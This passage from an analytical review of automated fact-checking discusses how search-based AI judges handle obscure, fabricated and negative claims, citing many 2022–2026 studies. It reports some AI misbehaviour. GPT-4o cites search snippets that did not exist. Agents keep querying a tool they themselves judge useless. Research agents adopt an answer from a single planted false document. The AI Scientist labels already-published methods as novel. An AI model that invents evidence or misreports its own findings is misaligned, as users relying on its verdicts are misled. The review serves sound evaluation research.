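On true claims, the baseline comes within 0.04 of FIRE on two test sets and beats it on the other. The baseline's score of 0.84 on FELM-WK looks like an error, because the paper lists 99 true and 85 false claims in that set, and those counts would give 0.70. Even with that correction, only the scores on false claims clearly distinguish a working judge from one that passes everything.

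The mix of true and false claims affects plain accuracy just as much. BingCheck originally had 3,581 true claims and 42 false ones, so a judge that passed every claim would have been right 98.8% of the time. For this reason, Xie and colleagues kept only 100 of the true claims. On AVeriTeC's development set, where most claims are false, Zhuang reports 24.4% accuracy for passing every claim.

Xie and colleagues also excluded claims that annotators had labelled "not supported" in BingCheck and one other dataset. This made sense for a system with only two verdicts, but it removed many of the claims for which the choice of verdict when the query budget runs out matters most.

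### What a larger budget buys

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested fact-checkers on 621 sentences from AI-written research reports. One fact-checker, which they adapted from the research agent GPT-Researcher, cost $0.18 per claim and was right 69.1% of the time. Searching more deeply raised its cost to $0.28 per claim and lowered its accuracy slightly, to 68.3%. Pavlíček and colleagues likewise found no consistent gain from extra searching.

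GPT-Researcher mainly erred by accepting loosely related text as support, and more searching gave it more such text. It passed 99% of the supported claims but also, judging from the published figures, roughly three-quarters of the unsupported ones. SAFE erred in the opposite direction, passing only 41% of the supported claims, because checkers that read only search snippets often default to "unsupported" when they don't find the evidence. SAFE's accuracy was 55.9% and FIRE's was 58.5%, both lower than the roughly 60% that would have come from passing every sentence.

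Spending more did help when it changed how closely the judge read. Huang and colleagues' own agent, which asks follow-up questions about each document it finds, was right on 83.4% of the claims, at $1.16 each. When it checked related claims in groups of ten, the cost fell to $0.21 and accuracy to 76.3%, still higher than GPT-Researcher's accuracy with the larger budget.

A judge could also estimate whether another search is worthwhile. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) built a rule for this in *Stop or Clarify?*. The system takes the estimated risk of stopping now, adds the average improvement from another search in similar earlier cases, and subtracts a fixed penalty for searching. It searches again if the total is above a threshold. Because the system has no access to the correct labels, it measures improvement by lower estimated risk and better-looking evidence.

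On 300 claims from SciFact, accuracy was 36.3% with no extra search allowed and 71.3% with one, and it stayed there up to a budget of 20. With a budget of five, the system used exactly one extra search on every claim, and Dong and colleagues reused that run for the budgets of 10, 15 and 20. The stopping rule therefore behaved like a fixed budget of one extra search on this dataset, and the results don't show whether a second extra search would have helped.

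Part of the increase from 36.3% to 71.3% may also come from the rest of the system, which uses a second language model for arbitration. Other systems that were allowed two extra searches reached at most 39.0%, although the best of them used only 0.28 extra searches per claim on average.

### Agents that keep searching with a broken tool

An agent can spend its whole budget on searches it recognises as useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a search tool and made it fail without telling them. Each question came with its own collection of ten paragraphs and a budget of eight actions. A failed search returned a paragraph belonging to another question. In some runs the tool never worked, and in others it recovered after one to three failures or broke down partway through.

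The team asked each agent, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether its latest result was useful. Where the team recorded these judgements, the agents rated a broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and stopped to answer on only one. When the program forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

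To find out what made the agents stop, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step of the search. In one group, every result so far had been useless. In the other, the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. An agent that responds to repeated failure should stop more often in the first group, but the open-weight models, working unaided, stopped less often there. Only Claude Sonnet 5 partly followed the evidence without prompting, and it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where five useless results in a row should have stopped it.

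Telling the smaller models that they had eight actions made them answer mostly on the eighth. Doubling the budget moved their answers to the sixteenth action and roughly doubled their searches on a broken tool, with no more success. A written instruction to stop after five useless results worked only partly. Enforcing the stop in the surrounding program worked reliably. After five useless results in a row, the program allowed only a final answer, which raised the success rates of five models by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points.

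The same rule raised success by 12.9 to 20.1 points on 292 claims from FEVER, but that gain doesn't justify using the rule in a fact-checking judge. The experiment counted an unanswered claim as wrong, and a random guess was right half the time, so an agent could raise its expected score by giving any verdict instead of none. A judge that can answer "not enough info" (NEI) should do so after five useless results, unless it has other evidence.

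A contradiction-only judge would fare worse with a broken tool. Its q would be zero, so it would refute nothing and pass every false claim when the budget ran out. Its log would show eight searches and no refutation. The agents' own judgements would have revealed the fault. A designer could use them by counting a search as a test of the claim only if it returned something relevant. The right number of failures to tolerate depends on the tool. Zhang and colleagues chose five for tools that recovered after at most three.

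### Stopping at a false answer

Agents can also stop too early, with most of their budget unused. *DRNOISE* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 questions, each with a searchable collection of documents. Two chains of records lead to the right answer, but no single document states it. A second version of each collection adds only one document, which states a wrong answer outright.

For example, one question asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The records show it was Brindle Components. The added document, a short review in a trade publication, names Orison Fabrication instead.

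| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Previously correct answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

One false document lowered the accuracy of four models by 66 to 88 percentage points. A fifth, Qwen3-32B, lost only 7 points, but its accuracy started at just 13%. The effect doesn't seem to depend on one agent program, since GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22% in a different one.

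A larger budget would not have helped, because the agents could take up to 100 steps but GPT-5.4 averaged only 7.1 searches without the false document and 4.5 with it. It found at least one of the true records every time, but it retrieved a complete chain of records for only 16 of the 100 questions when the false document was present, compared with 45 when it was absent. When given all the records at once, it answered 91 questions correctly despite the false document. So it could usually work out the answer from the records but stopped searching before it had collected them. Stopping early doesn't explain every failure, because in two of three runs examined closely the agent had retrieved a refutation and still gave the false answer.

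Instructions helped somewhat. In one set of runs, a general reminder to verify the evidence raised GPT-5.4's correct answers from 12 to 28 out of 100. A more specific warning, about summaries that directly state an answer, raised them to 67, but a designer can write that warning only after anticipating the problem.

These agents were answering questions, but a judge checking the claim that Orison Fabrication met both conditions would face the same documents. The trade review looks like support, so a support-required judge could pass the claim too. The contradiction-only judge needs to find only that Orison missed one condition, but that may still take several records, and the judge passes the claim if it stops before it has them.

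### Finding a refutation before stopping

*DRNOISE* also contains a theorem about this race between finding a refutation and stopping. Suppose that refuting a false answer takes m stages, such as finding a shipment's due date, finding its arrival date and matching the supplier's code to its name. Before each search, the agent stops with probability at most h. If it continues, the search completes at least one stage with probability at least g. Both limits must hold at every point before the refutation is complete, whatever the agent has read so far. The probability that it finds the refutation within B searches is then at least:

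Σ (from t = m to B) C(t − 1, m − 1) × [(1 − h)g]^m × [(1 − h)(1 − g)]^(t − m)

Each term is the probability, for an agent that only just meets the conditions, of completing the last stage on search number t. The factor C(t − 1, m − 1) counts the possible orders of the earlier successful and unsuccessful searches. As the budget grows without limit, the sum approaches:

[(1 − h)g / (h + (1 − h)g)]^m

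With h = 0.2 and g = 0.5, the agent stops with probability 0.2 at each step, makes progress with probability 0.4 and searches without progress with probability 0.4. With an unlimited budget, steps without progress only delay the outcome. Progress is twice as likely as stopping, so the agent completes a single stage with probability 2/3 and all three stages with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 0.30.

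| Stages needed | 5 searches | 10 searches | No limit | No limit, with h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.660 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 0.202 | 0.293 | 0.296 | 0.548 |

For a one-stage refutation, going from five searches to an unlimited number adds less than 0.01. For a three-stage refutation, a larger budget helps at first, but halving the probability of stopping helps much more. A designer who wants more refutations should therefore examine why the judge stops before considering a larger budget.

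The bound is a guarantee for the worst agent that meets the conditions, and other agents may do better. The paper did not measure h or g for any of the models it tested, so the table's figures are not estimates of those models' performance.

The theorem also explains how an agent can do perfectly on a clean collection and badly on one with a false document. Take an agent that makes progress with every search and never stops early unless it has seen a direct answer. It is always right when the false document is absent, but when the document is present and the agent has a 0.2 probability of stopping before each of three stages, it gives the false answer 49% of the time. Testing a judge only on collections without misleading pages would miss this weakness.

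An agent may find a refutation and still give the false answer. If it does this in a tenth of the cases where it finds one, the one-stage limit on false answers rises from 33% to 40%, even with unlimited searches.

All of these guarantees require g to be above zero, and it cannot be when no refutation exists. In the earlier example, 60% of false claims have no refutation. An agent that only just meets the conditions would then refute 27% of all false claims if each refutation takes one stage and 12% if each takes three, no matter how many searches it is allowed.

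## Why obscure and fabricated claims escape refutation

A page can refute a claim by denying it or by stating something incompatible with it. Outright denials are rare because people seldom deny what nobody has said, so most refutations are incidental. For example, one claim in FEVER is that Telemundo is an English-language television network. Anyone who describes Telemundo as a Spanish-language network refutes this claim, even if they have never heard it. Few such descriptions exist for an obscure subject and often none for an invented one, and running more queries can't create them.

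### What nobody has written down

*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) contrasts the Telemundo claim with the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the Covid-19 vaccine. If the shark claim were true, reliable sources would probably have reported it. Since it was false, nobody had a reason to write that making the vaccine would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers could refute it only after establishing that it rested on a false premise about squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. Later searches could then find the refutation in their article.

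Nobody has recorded the birthplace, employer or prizes of an invented person such as Ansel Corvane, so no page about him can conflict with a claim. An invented event involving real people is easier to refute. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) asked language models about invented meetings between people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Historians have no reason to deny that the two met, but their biographies refute the claim because Watt died in 1819 and Nietzsche was born in 1844.

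A judge can check some invented names against a register. Ravichander and colleagues looked up software packages in the Python Package Index and paper titles in Semantic Scholar, a large index of research. A package missing from the Python Package Index probably doesn't exist, but a missing paper is weaker evidence because a paper index is less complete. Searching the open web is a poorer test. Ravichander and colleagues found that many of the packages that models invented already appeared in text used to train language models. A web search could therefore return a page that mentions an invented package, and a judge might take that page as support.

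For real but minor subjects, the usual problem is a missing detail. A local history might mention that Ruth Ellery worked for the council without giving the years, and only a page that covers the years can refute a claim about 1962. Even national statistics have such gaps. Glockner and colleagues give the example of a claim that 55% of all women in Morocco and 90% of rural women there are illiterate. No comparable statistics existed, and the fact-checkers rejected the claim because it relied on a decade-old document from the US aid agency.

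### Three claims that look the same

A judge's search can return nothing whether a claim is true, false or fabricated. Suppose Ellery became deputy clerk in 1960, but a language model gives the year as 1955.

| | Obscure and true | Obscure and false | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Ellery was deputy clerk in 1962 | Ellery was deputy clerk in 1955 | Corvane won the Halvern Medal |
| Search finds | Nothing relevant | Nothing relevant | Nothing relevant |
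| Record that would settle it | The council's minute book | The council's minute book | None |
| Contradiction-only judge | Passes it (correct) | Passes it (wrong) | Passes it (wrong) |

Suppose a judge checks 100 claims of each kind at the earlier illustrative rates for obscure subjects (s = 0.10 and d = 0.02) and can never refute a fabricated claim. A contradiction-only judge passes 298 of the 300 claims, and only 100 of those are true. A support-required judge passes 10 claims, all true, and fails the other 90 true ones.

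A person following up these claims could visit the archive to check the one about Ellery, but would do better to ask where the one about Corvane came from. Glockner and colleagues report that journalists treat "How do you know that?" as the central question of verification, but a judge that sees only the text of the claim can't pursue it.

### False claims that nobody has refuted yet

Professional fact-checkers rely heavily on that question. Glockner and colleagues examined how PolitiFact and Snopes refuted 100 false or mostly false claims. They set aside 25 that involved scam pages, altered images or similar problems, and sorted the other 75 by the main reason for the verdict.

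| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that the claim's own source or reasoning did not support it | 35 | 47% |
| Found evidence that contradicted the claim itself | 20 | 27% |
| Traced it to an unreliable source, such as a satirical article | 14 | 19% |
| Found no trusted evidence for it | 5 | 7% |
| Relied on expert statements | 1 | 1% |

Only the 20 claims in the second row had the kind of refutation that a judge could recognise from the claim and a page alone. For 49 others, the fact-checkers had to know what the claim was based on. One of these was that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank accounts in 2022. The tax legislation behind this claim contains no such provision, but it doesn't explicitly contradict the claim either. It counts against the claim only for someone who knows that the claim misreads it.

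The sample is small and comes from two American organisations that choose prominent claims, so the 27% is not a refutation rate for claims in general. Claims from a language model may be refuted even less often, because details a model invents often have no source to trace.

Once fact-checkers publish an article, a search can find it, which makes judges look better in tests than they would on new claims. Glockner and colleagues looked for such leaked verdicts in MultiFC, a large dataset that pairs fact-checked claims with Google results. For 69.7% of its 16,244 false claims, at least one result came from a fact-checking article or discussed whether the claim was true. They manually checked the results for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaked verdicts for another 32. Only 15 of the 100 had a refutation from any other source, while 40 had supporting results, and for 35 of those the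 supporting text was itself misinformation.

Leaked verdicts had a large effect on a small trained language model, which correctly labeled 59% of PolitiFact claims with leaked evidence and 26% of those without. The two groups of claims differ in other ways, but comparing the same claims with and without the leaked text also showed an effect.

### What later work made of the missing evidence

Later benchmarks were designed to remove the leaks. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) introduced QuanTemp++, whose searches exclude more than 150 fact-checking sites and request pages published before the claim. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) excluded well-known fact-checking sites and any search result that mentioned a fact-check, which left 667 claims with no evidence.

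Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, estimated when the evidence in AVeriTeC appeared. For 54% of 2,513 claims, they found no evidence they could date to before the claim. The true share without earlier evidence is probably lower, because only about 40% of the stored answers had a reliable publication date and the method dropped most of the others.

Lu and Setiawan then asked the language model Qwen3-14B for a true-or-false verdict on each claim. It was right 78.2% of the time with only the earlier evidence and 84.4% with all of it. Much of this gain came from claims with no earlier evidence. For claims with some earlier evidence, adding the rest raised accuracy by 3.1 points, which they treat as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. On QuanTemp++, where little of the evidence was later than the claim, they found almost no difference.

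These accuracy figures don't show how often the model found a refutation. Without any evidence, it was still right 75.3% of the time, partly because it had memorized some outcomes and partly because most of the claims were false. Lu and Setiawan suggest that it matters more how often good counter-evidence exists before a false claim spreads, because that limits every system that checks claims as they appear.

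Pavlíček and colleagues found that accuracy on AVeriTeC was lower with full collections than with small ones, which fits this concern. The small collections held the annotators' own answers, which sometimes repeat a fact-checker's conclusion, while the full ones held archived web pages. With the web pages, the judge did much worse than always answering "refuted", which would have been right 66% of the time. Missing pages explain part of the drop, since only 39 of 99 claims had all the pages cited by the annotators in the full collections.

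There is a good argument for letting judges use earlier fact-checks. *Attacks by Content* (2025) notes that researchers regard this as cheating, but that it works very well in practice because misleading claims often recur. For a claim that has circulated for months, the lack of a fact-check may even be some evidence that it is true. Fact-checkers publish mostly negative verdicts, so a famous falsehood is more likely than a famous truth to have its own article. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those on Snopes rate a claim true or mostly true. This reasoning doesn't extend to Corvane's medal, because fact-checkers don't investigate a sentence that a model wrote for one user.

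### Searches that return the wrong pages

Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd call a search term a "data void" when little or no reliable material exists on it. A search engine still ranks whatever pages it has, so anyone who writes about the term early can supply most of what people find. Glockner and colleagues cite this work to explain why misinformation spreads where demand for information exceeds the supply of credible answers.

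Searching to check a story can mislead people in this way. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Nature, 2024), Kevin Aslett and colleagues ran five experiments in which people judged news articles. Searching online to check a false article made people more likely to believe it, mainly when their searches returned lower-quality pages. The experiments tested news stories rather than claims about town clerks, but a judge that reads the same search results faces the same risk.

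In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) tested something closer to a search-based judge. They had two language models, GPT-4o and GLM, write 92 news stories from prompts containing a deliberate error, such as a wrong date or an event that never happened. They split the stories into 1,337 claims and checked each by hand. One claim from a local story was that Watertown, Massachusetts, would host a free rave in Arsenal Park on 15 July 2024.

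Without a search tool, GPT-4o did far worse on local news than on national news. For claims from its own stories, it gave no verdict, a wrong verdict or a right verdict for a bad reason on 80% of 201 local claims and 39% of 496 national ones. On GLM's stories, the figures were 75% and 31%. Yao and colleagues suggest that national events appear more often in the training data.

When GPT-4o was given up to five Google results for each of the 697 claims from its own stories, the share of claims it couldn't assess fell from 45% to 16%, but wrong verdicts rose from 4.7% to 13%. The effect differed sharply between true and false claims.

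| GPT-4o's verdict | True claims, no search | True claims, with search | False claims, no search | False claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 143 (87%) | 112 (68%) | 206 (39%) | 381 (72%) |
| Wrong | 4 (2%) | 24 (15%) | 29 (5%) | 68 (13%) |
| None | 18 (11%) | 29 (18%) | 297 (56%) | 83 (16%) |

Searching helped GPT-4o reject false claims but made it worse at recognising true ones. Irrelevant results caused 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts. After a search result linked the pianist Bruce Liu with Chopin's second piano concerto, GPT-4o wrongly rejected the claim that he had played the first in the final of the 2021 Chopin Competition. Yao and colleagues did not report the results with search separately for local and national news, so the study doesn't show whether searching narrowed the gap between them.

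Google returned nothing for 114 claims. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them, and 64 of those verdicts were right. Yao and colleagues suspect that the empty results prompted the model to guess "false". About three-quarters of all the claims were false, so this guess would usually be right here, but it would usually be wrong on a set of mostly true claims.

Some verdicts cited search results that did not exist. One claim said that the basketball player Russell Westbrook had congratulated "PG" on an amazing career. The search returned no results, but GPT-4o wrote that the "provided snippets" showed that Paul George had announced his retirement. It first called the claim false, then concluded that it was accurate.

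Models also differ in what they guess about unfamiliar names. Lu and Setiawan replaced the names in AVeriTeC claims with placeholders and asked models for verdicts without evidence. The share of true claims that Qwen3-14B correctly labelled true fell from 42% to 13%, because it called nearly everything false. For the much older GPT-2-XL, the share rose from 39% to 69%. With no evidence about either, a judge that guesses "false" would be right about Corvane and wrong about Ellery's post in 1962.

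### More obscure subjects, more undecided claims

The audit of GPT-5-mini's claims mentioned earlier is part of a larger project, *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), in which three language models wrote roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. Each model first wrote about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about the subjects linked from that article, and so on. GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, compared up to ten claims from each sampled article with the subject's Wikipedia page.

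In a random sample of 1,000 articles by GPT-5-mini, 567 had subjects with a Wikipedia page. For those 567, the page supported an average of 68.4% of an article's claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. Separate samples show how these shares changed with the number of links from Bush.

| Links from the first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Supported | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
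| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The one-link row covers only ten articles, but the trend continues through the larger samples. Topics differ in a similar way. In articles by the model DeepSeek, 17.4% of claims about the US civil rights movement were undecided, compared with 24.8% of claims about Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, where fewer subjects had a Wikipedia page. For both topics, 2.3% of claims were refuted.

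Another 433 subjects in the random sample had no Wikipedia page. Searches of vetted websites found usable pages for 311 of them. Those pages supported 57.6% of the claims about these subjects, refuted 0.6% and left 41.8% undecided. The percentages exclude the other 122 subjects. Counting every claim about those 122 as undecided would raise the undecided share to about 58%.

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that GPT-5-mini doesn't make more false statements about distant subjects, and that the available evidence doesn't cover the model's knowledge. The figures don't establish this. The refuted share is the share of claims that are false multiplied by d, the rate at which false claims are refuted. At six links, a refuted share of 1.0% could mean that 2% of the claims were false and d was 0.5, or that 40% were false and d was 0.025. Both are possible because 43% of the claims were undecided. Inferring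 accuracy from the low refuted share uses the same reasoning as a contradiction-only judge.

The share of undecided claims may also overstate how many are uncheckable. The system searched for the subject's name rather than the individual claim, so it could have missed a page that settled a particular detail. Even for 1,000 of the most-edited subjects on Wikipedia, the subject's page left 13.3% of GPT-5-mini's claims undecided.

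"Refuted" was the least reliable of the labels. A human checker agreed with 82% of a sample of 33 refuted verdicts based on Wikipedia and with seven of ten based on other sites. The judge already had instructions never to treat silence as a refutation. A program also changed "refuted" to "insufficient" if the judge's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention". This changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts. Saeed and Razniewski expected this weakness, because people and the judge most often disagree about whether a page contradicts a claim or merely omits it.

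### Labelling unverifiable details as hallucinated

Some developers count a detail as an error when a search neither supports nor refutes it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors that flag invented names, dates and citations while a language model is writing. To produce the training labels, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each detail and marked it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The team treated both of the last two labels as hallucinated.

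This is a support-required judge. If Claude couldn't confirm a highly specific or obscure claim, the instructions required it to answer "insufficient information" and not guess.

A human annotator independently checked 50 details and agreed with the labels on 84% of them. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

The team also planted 904 errors in text reworded from Wikipedia, and Claude flagged 729 of them (81%). It missed the rest because it never picked out the altered words for checking. Whenever it labeled an altered detail, it chose one of the two labels that counted as hallucinated. But it also flagged 15.8% of the details the team had left unchanged.

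Obeso and colleagues point out that material from Wikipedia is probably easier to verify than a model's natural errors. False alarms are probably more common for true details about obscure subjects. Parts of the training data also lean towards well-known subjects. For court cases, the team used famous decisions because models often refused to answer questions about lesser-known ones.

The choice of labels is reasonable for a detector that warns readers, since a false alarm takes them only a moment to check. Still, an inconclusive search can't establish that a claim is hallucinated. How often that label is right depends on how often the model invents obscure details, which a test on Wikipedia text doesn't measure. The paper doesn't give separate counts of "not supported" and "insufficient information" for the 729 errors, so we can't tell how many a contradiction-only judge would have caught.

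### Measuring the refutation rate with planted claims

A designer can estimate d by giving the judge claims known to be false and measuring the share it refutes. These planted claims need to be as obscure as the ones the judge will meet in use. Suppose 80 of 100 planted claims are about well-documented subjects, with a d of 0.90, and 20 are about obscure ones, with a d of 0.02. The judge will refute about 72 of the 100, for an average d of about 0.72. A designer who applied this average to an obscure claim would conclude that surviving the search had raised its probability of being true from 0.50 to 0.78, when it had raised it only to 0.505.

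A designer can match obscurity by collecting true claims of the kind the judge will check and changing one detail in each. For example, the designer could change the date of Ellery's entry in the minute book from 1962 to 1955. The false claim is then about the same person, with the same scant coverage. Running the judge on the true versions as well gives the confirmation rate, s, and the rate of mistaken refutations, f. Claims about fabricated people and works need a separate group, because their refutation rate may be close to zero even where the rate for real but obscure subjects is not.

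A planted claim should count as refuted only if the judge retrieved text that conflicts with it. Otherwise, a judge that guesses "false" after every empty search will appear to have an excellent refutation rate. In the study of AI-written news, GPT-4o with search called 72% of the false claims and 15% of the true claims false. The 72% can't stand in for d because it includes verdicts that followed empty searches. It also combines local and national stories.

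Several studies come close to making the measurement. Obeso and colleagues planted many errors, but on subjects that Wikipedia covers, and they counted "insufficient information" as a successful detection. Kumar's test separated contradictions from neutral results, but covered only 11 fabricated claims about one film.

Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, inserted fabrications into conversations with nine language models, including a non-existent expert, "Professor Eleanor Vance of the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology", and a fictitious agreement called the 1887 Copenhagen Accords. Three other models scored the replies for accuracy from 0 to 1, and 18% of the replies to a fabrication scored below 0.5. The tested models had no search tool, so the test measured how well they resisted a false premise rather than how well a search could refute one. Baxi also didn't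 grade the fabrications by difficulty.

A fairly small test can show that a judge is unable to refute obscure claims. If it refutes 2 of 100 planted claims, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.6% to 7%. Even if d were 7%, a claim with a 50% chance of being true would have only a 52% chance after surviving the search. It is harder to show that a judge is good enough. If the designer needs d to be at least 95%, the judge would have to refute all 100 planted claims for the whole interval to lie above that level.

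To find what needs fixing, a person can check, for each planted claim the judge missed, whether a refuting page exists, whether the search returned it, and whether the judge read it correctly. If most of the missed claims have no refuting page, the judge should answer "not enough information" for claims of that kind.

The designer should repeat the measurement when the mix of claims changes, for instance because training on the judge's verdicts has pushed a model towards claims that nobody can check. The planted claims also have to stay off the public web. If one about Ansel Corvane appeared online, the next search for his name could return it as support. Yao and colleagues share their false news stories only on request, partly to keep them out of later models' training data.

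## Claims that only a failed search can confirm

Most of the claims discussed so far are that something happened, so a single page could establish them. Other claims are that something never happened or doesn't exist, such as "Ruth Ellery never sat on her town council", "no earlier paper proposed this method", or "this is the only recorded case". Few pages state such things outright, so a judge can usually confirm them only by looking for a counterexample and not finding one.

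The confirmation rate s is close to zero for these claims, as it was for the claim that nobody died on a particular flight. An empty search therefore counts in the claim's favour, by an amount that depends on the refutation rate d. For Ellery, d depends on whether anyone put the council's records online. Novelty claims are a favourable case for relying on a failed search, because if one is false, an earlier paper refutes it, and so there is nearly always something to find. The judge may still fail to retrieve that paper, or may read it without recognising the same idea in different words. Researchers have tested novelty checks in some detail.

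### The novelty check in The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist is a program from Sakana AI that generates ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the papers. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes how the program discards ideas that are too close to existing work. A language model checks each idea in up to ten rounds. In each round it can send one query to Semantic Scholar, which returns the top ten papers with their abstracts, so the model sees at most 100 results for each idea.

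The model is prompted to be "a harsh critic for novelty" and to call an idea novel if it has not found a significantly overlapping paper "after sufficient searching". This applies the contradiction-only rule to the claim that nobody has done this before. The prompt doesn't define "sufficient", and the model may decide in any round, including the first, before it has any search results.

If a search reaches its ten-round limit without a decision from the model, the program labels the idea not novel by default, according to Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*. Two searches that find nothing can therefore produce opposite labels, depending on whether the model signaled that it had finished.

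In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the AI Scientist on energy-efficient recommender systems. They supplied two ideas, and the program, running on GPT-4o, generated ten more. It labelled all 12 novel, including micro-batching, a well-known way of training a model on small slices of data. Another was e-fold cross-validation, a recent method for testing models with less computation, which they had supplied knowing it was already published.

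Semantic Scholar held papers on e-fold cross-validation under that name. The program can take up to 20 rounds to look for related work when it writes a paper, but its manuscript on the method didn't cite those papers. Beel and colleagues think the program probably relies on matching keywords instead of understanding the research. That can't be the whole explanation, since a keyword search for the method's name should have found them. Either the model never searched for the name or it overlooked the results, and we could tell which from a log of its queries.

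Twelve ideas on one topic aren't enough to estimate the program's error rate. The program rejected some ideas in earlier trials, so it doesn't pass everything. Some labels also depend on the claim's wording. For example, "micro-batching is new" is false, but "nobody has used micro-batching to save energy in a recommender system" might be true.

### The same check with a newer model

Liu and colleagues audited seven novelty checks, including this one, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 wherever a check needed a language model as judge. They took 95 papers published after the model's training data ended and had the model rewrite each as four research proposals, with wording increasingly different from the original. Each check compared the proposal with a pool of up to 20 papers, once with the original paper in the pool and once without it. A good check rejects the proposal when the original is in the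 pool and passes it when the original is absent.

The team also collected 400 AI-generated proposals containing something absent from the earlier literature that researchers later published. A good check passes these too. The table shows four existing checks and the team's own, ClaimNov.

| Check | Rejected with the original in the pool (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Rejected ideas that researchers later published |
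|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

In 2025 The AI Scientist passed all 12 ideas, but in this audit it rejected about half of the ideas that researchers later published. The audit used a newer model and replaced Semantic Scholar with a small pool of papers ranked by similarity of meaning, and either change may explain the difference. The filter from Si and colleagues compares a proposal with five papers one at a time and rejects it on any match, so it has five chances to make a mistaken refutation. AutoResearchClaw compares only words and missed 295 of the 380 rewritten papers.

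CoI-Agent's figures illustrate how much the reliability of a pass depends on retrieval. Suppose that half of all proposals repeat earlier work. If the earlier paper is always in the pool, a proposal that CoI-Agent passes has a 0.97 probability of being new. If the search puts the earlier paper in the pool only half the time, the probability falls to 0.66, even though the judge reads equally well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed pools provide little evidence about searching.

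CoI-Agent also treats an idea as novel if its search returns nothing. This default had no effect in the audit, because a ranked pool always returns its closest papers. With a live search engine, an outage would make every idea look new.

A designer must also decide what counts as a counterexample. ClaimNov splits a proposal into one to four contributions, looks for earlier versions of each, and then has a judge weigh the whole set. Changing the rule to reject a proposal if any central contribution already existed let ClaimNov catch all 380 rewritten papers, but it also raised the rejection rate for ideas that researchers later published from 1.5% to 56.8%. Most research reuses something, so an earlier paper can refute the claim that every part of a proposal is new without refuting the claim that the proposal as a whole is new.

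These rates could differ with other material. Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and judged the proposals, and a language model decided which ideas researchers had later published.

### Open problems that somebody had solved

Mathematicians have had to check many such claims since AI systems began to solve open problems. One website lists the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. Marking a problem as open claims that nobody has published a solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* reports that this claim was wrong for problem 1043, whose solution was in a 1961 paper by Christian Pommerenke.

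By the time *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) appeared, mathematicians had begun posting failed AI literature searches on the website as a "soft certificate" that no solution had been published.

Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia worked through 700 problems marked open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, reports that it settled 13, of which eight already had solutions in the literature and five seemed new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that it solved four open problems on its own. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), many of the 700 were listed as open because the literature was obscure, not because they were hard. The 13 are not a representative sample of the 700, because a problem that an AI system can solve is also more likely to have been solved already by a person. The prior odds of novelty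 are therefore lower for the results that need checking.

The survey also counts entries in a public register of AI work on Erdős problems, with data to the end of June 2026. By one of its two counts, 57 results with little human involvement had no known comparable earlier work, and another 24 had earlier work that somebody identified only afterwards. About 30% of these 81 results therefore lost their apparent novelty. That share is a minimum, because further searching could find earlier work for some of the 57 but is unlikely to restore the novelty of the 24.

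An earlier answer can also exist without any page stating it. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a project on Banach spaces, lists 126 full solutions, 140 questions that the literature had already answered, and 116 whose answers the literature implied. A result may follow from a more general theorem or appear under other terminology, so a judge could read the decisive paper and see no refutation in it. For this reason, the project calls its claims of novelty provisional.

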